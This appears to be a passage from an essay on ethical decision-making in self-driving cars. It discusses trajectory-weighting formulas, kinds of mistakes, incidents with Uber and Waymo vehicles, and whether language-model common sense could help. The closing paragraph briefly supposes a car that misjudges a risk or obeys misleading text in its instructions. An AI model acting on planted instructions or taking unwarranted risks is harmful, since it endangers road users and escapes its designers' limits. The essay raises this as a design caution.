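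But the balance is easy to circumvent because it depends only on the weights. It multiplies every trajectory's score by the same amount, so it never changes their order. If the cyclist's weight were 1% and the other two shared the rest, all the scores would shrink to about 2% of their original size, and the car would choose almost as if the cyclist didn't exist. The tiny scores would help only if a person or another program checked them.

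The formulas are also only guesses about what people want. Suryana and colleagues cite research showing that cyclists behave differently when a car follows them for a long time, but no cyclist approved the formula. They acknowledge that their method assumes the formulas represent people's reasons correctly. The proposal can therefore make a car more responsive to people's interests, and its choices easier to inspect, but only as far as its designers understand those interests.

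### What would understanding add?

Purves and colleagues distinguish between mistakes about the facts, mistakes in carrying out a decision, and moral mistakes. Moral understanding would directly help only with the last kind. It wouldn't have helped Uber's software predict where Elaine Herzberg was going, and it wouldn't shorten a car's stopping distance.

Recognising that harming a pedestrian is wrong could help when rules conflict or don't cover a situation, as happened when some of Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. A driver who knows that the bus has its lights on to protect children would not drive past it to get out of its way. After the collision in San Francisco, a driver who cared about the injured woman would have wanted to know where she was before moving the car.

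Moral understanding might help most before any emergency. Someone who understands why children matter, and how they behave, will slow down outside a school at drop-off time without a rule that says so. A car can spend a second or two on this kind of thinking, so the slowness of written reasoning matters less than it would once a child is in the road.

Much of that gain depends on common sense, which a car could have without consciousness or any sense of right and wrong. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) called computers' lack of common sense probably the most serious objection to robot ethics. Language models have since acquired a great deal of it. A model that linked a school, drop-off time and parked cars to the need for a lower speed would protect children even if it didn't understand why they deserve protection.

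A car that used its own judgement could also judge badly. It might wrongly conclude that a risk was worth taking, or respond to misleading text in its instructions, and engineers would find it harder to predict than a car that followed fixed limits. One cautious design would let this judgement slow the car or leave more room, but never relax the limits on harm. Even that needs care, because stopping suddenly in traffic can hurt people too.
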